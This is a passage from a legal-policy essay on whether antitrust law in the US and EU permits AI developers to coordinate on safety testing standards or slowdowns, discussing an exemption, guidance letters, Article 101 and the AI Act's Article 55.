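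Competition can reduce risk if customers value safety and can judge it, because a careless developer then loses business. Amodei partly agrees, and writes that Anthropic has tried to get companies to compete on safety. But few customers can tell how well a model resists misuse, so competition may instead reward the developer that tests least. A published minimum test, which every developer is free to exceed, could ease the problem by giving customers something to compare.

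Several antitrust specialists think existing law is flexible enough. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room to work together on safety than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts on this question. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in agency guidance. One wrote that a standard-setting organisation might address safety concerns within the current framework. Another recalled a "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and asked for prompt replies to companies that seek advice. The Chamber, a business lobby, chose the experts and quotes them anonymously, so the survey is better evidence of the arguments than of how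 many lawyers hold each view.

One panel member objected to weighing safety against competition at all, citing *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978). The US Supreme Court there rejected an engineers' association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work. EU law is more open to such an argument, through Article 101(3) and the *Wouters* line of cases, but sets strict conditions. American developers may therefore have a somewhat better legal basis for a binding safety rule in Europe than at home.

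### Who is right about standards?

Opponents of an exemption have the better argument when a standard is voluntary and drafted in the open. Its drafters know the four EU conditions in advance and can meet them at modest cost. An exemption with the same conditions would add little, and one without them would remove a strong reason to let smaller rivals take part. Those rivals may be the only participants who object when a test is needlessly expensive.

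The evidence that uncertainty has held back such standards is also thin. Felstead points out that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in their joint exercise of 2025, possibly because they feared scrutiny. Concerns about trade secrets and security would explain that choice just as well. Despite the uncertainty, the members of the Frontier Model Forum have published recommendations and shared information about threats, and three of them are planning a new standards body. Still, nobody can count the projects that lawyers stopped early. Small developers and non-profits, which cannot afford a long legal opinion, may have dropped more of them than large companies did.

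Felstead's argument is stronger for a binding minimum, such as the five developers' test. Such a minimum does not meet the third condition, and the Guidelines do not settle whether the evidence for it would be good enough. The developers could spend months preparing a defence and still be wrong. A guidance letter suits this problem better than an exemption, because the Commission can approve a two-year duty to test based on the facts of that case, without approving every later agreement described as a safety measure. If the Commission refused to answer serious requests for guidance, the case for legislation would become much stronger.

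An exemption matters most for a coordinated slowdown, because the legal obstacle is the agreement's purpose and clearer guidance might only confirm that the agreement is unlawful. The fear of litigation over a slowdown is real, as the US lawsuit described in Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026) shows. But standards rarely need the same protection, so the difficulty of agreeing to slow down is a poor reason to exempt them. A consortium should put its standards and any slowdown in separate agreements, so that doubts about the slowdown do not also threaten its safety tests.

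### A US exemption in Europe

Congress can change US antitrust law but not Article 101. Under the Court of Justice's first *Wood Pulp* judgment, a US waiver that permitted but did not require AI developers to coordinate would not protect them in the EU. The European Commission could still investigate an agreement they carried out there, and customers in the EU could still sue.

Developers could try to limit an exempted agreement to the US, but this would be hard for AI because a company usually develops one model for all its markets. A joint promise to delay the model would therefore also delay it in Europe. A duty to test is easier to limit to the US, because the contract could leave each member free to sell untested models in the EU. That would protect the members from Article 101 but lose the safety gain.

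Constantin notes that Article 55 of the AI Act has, since August 2025, required much of what Amodei's September essay describes, including adversarial testing under standardised protocols. Developers need no exemption to comply with those duties. They can also write a common test protocol to help them comply, provided they keep the drafting open and do not use it to agree on when to release their models.
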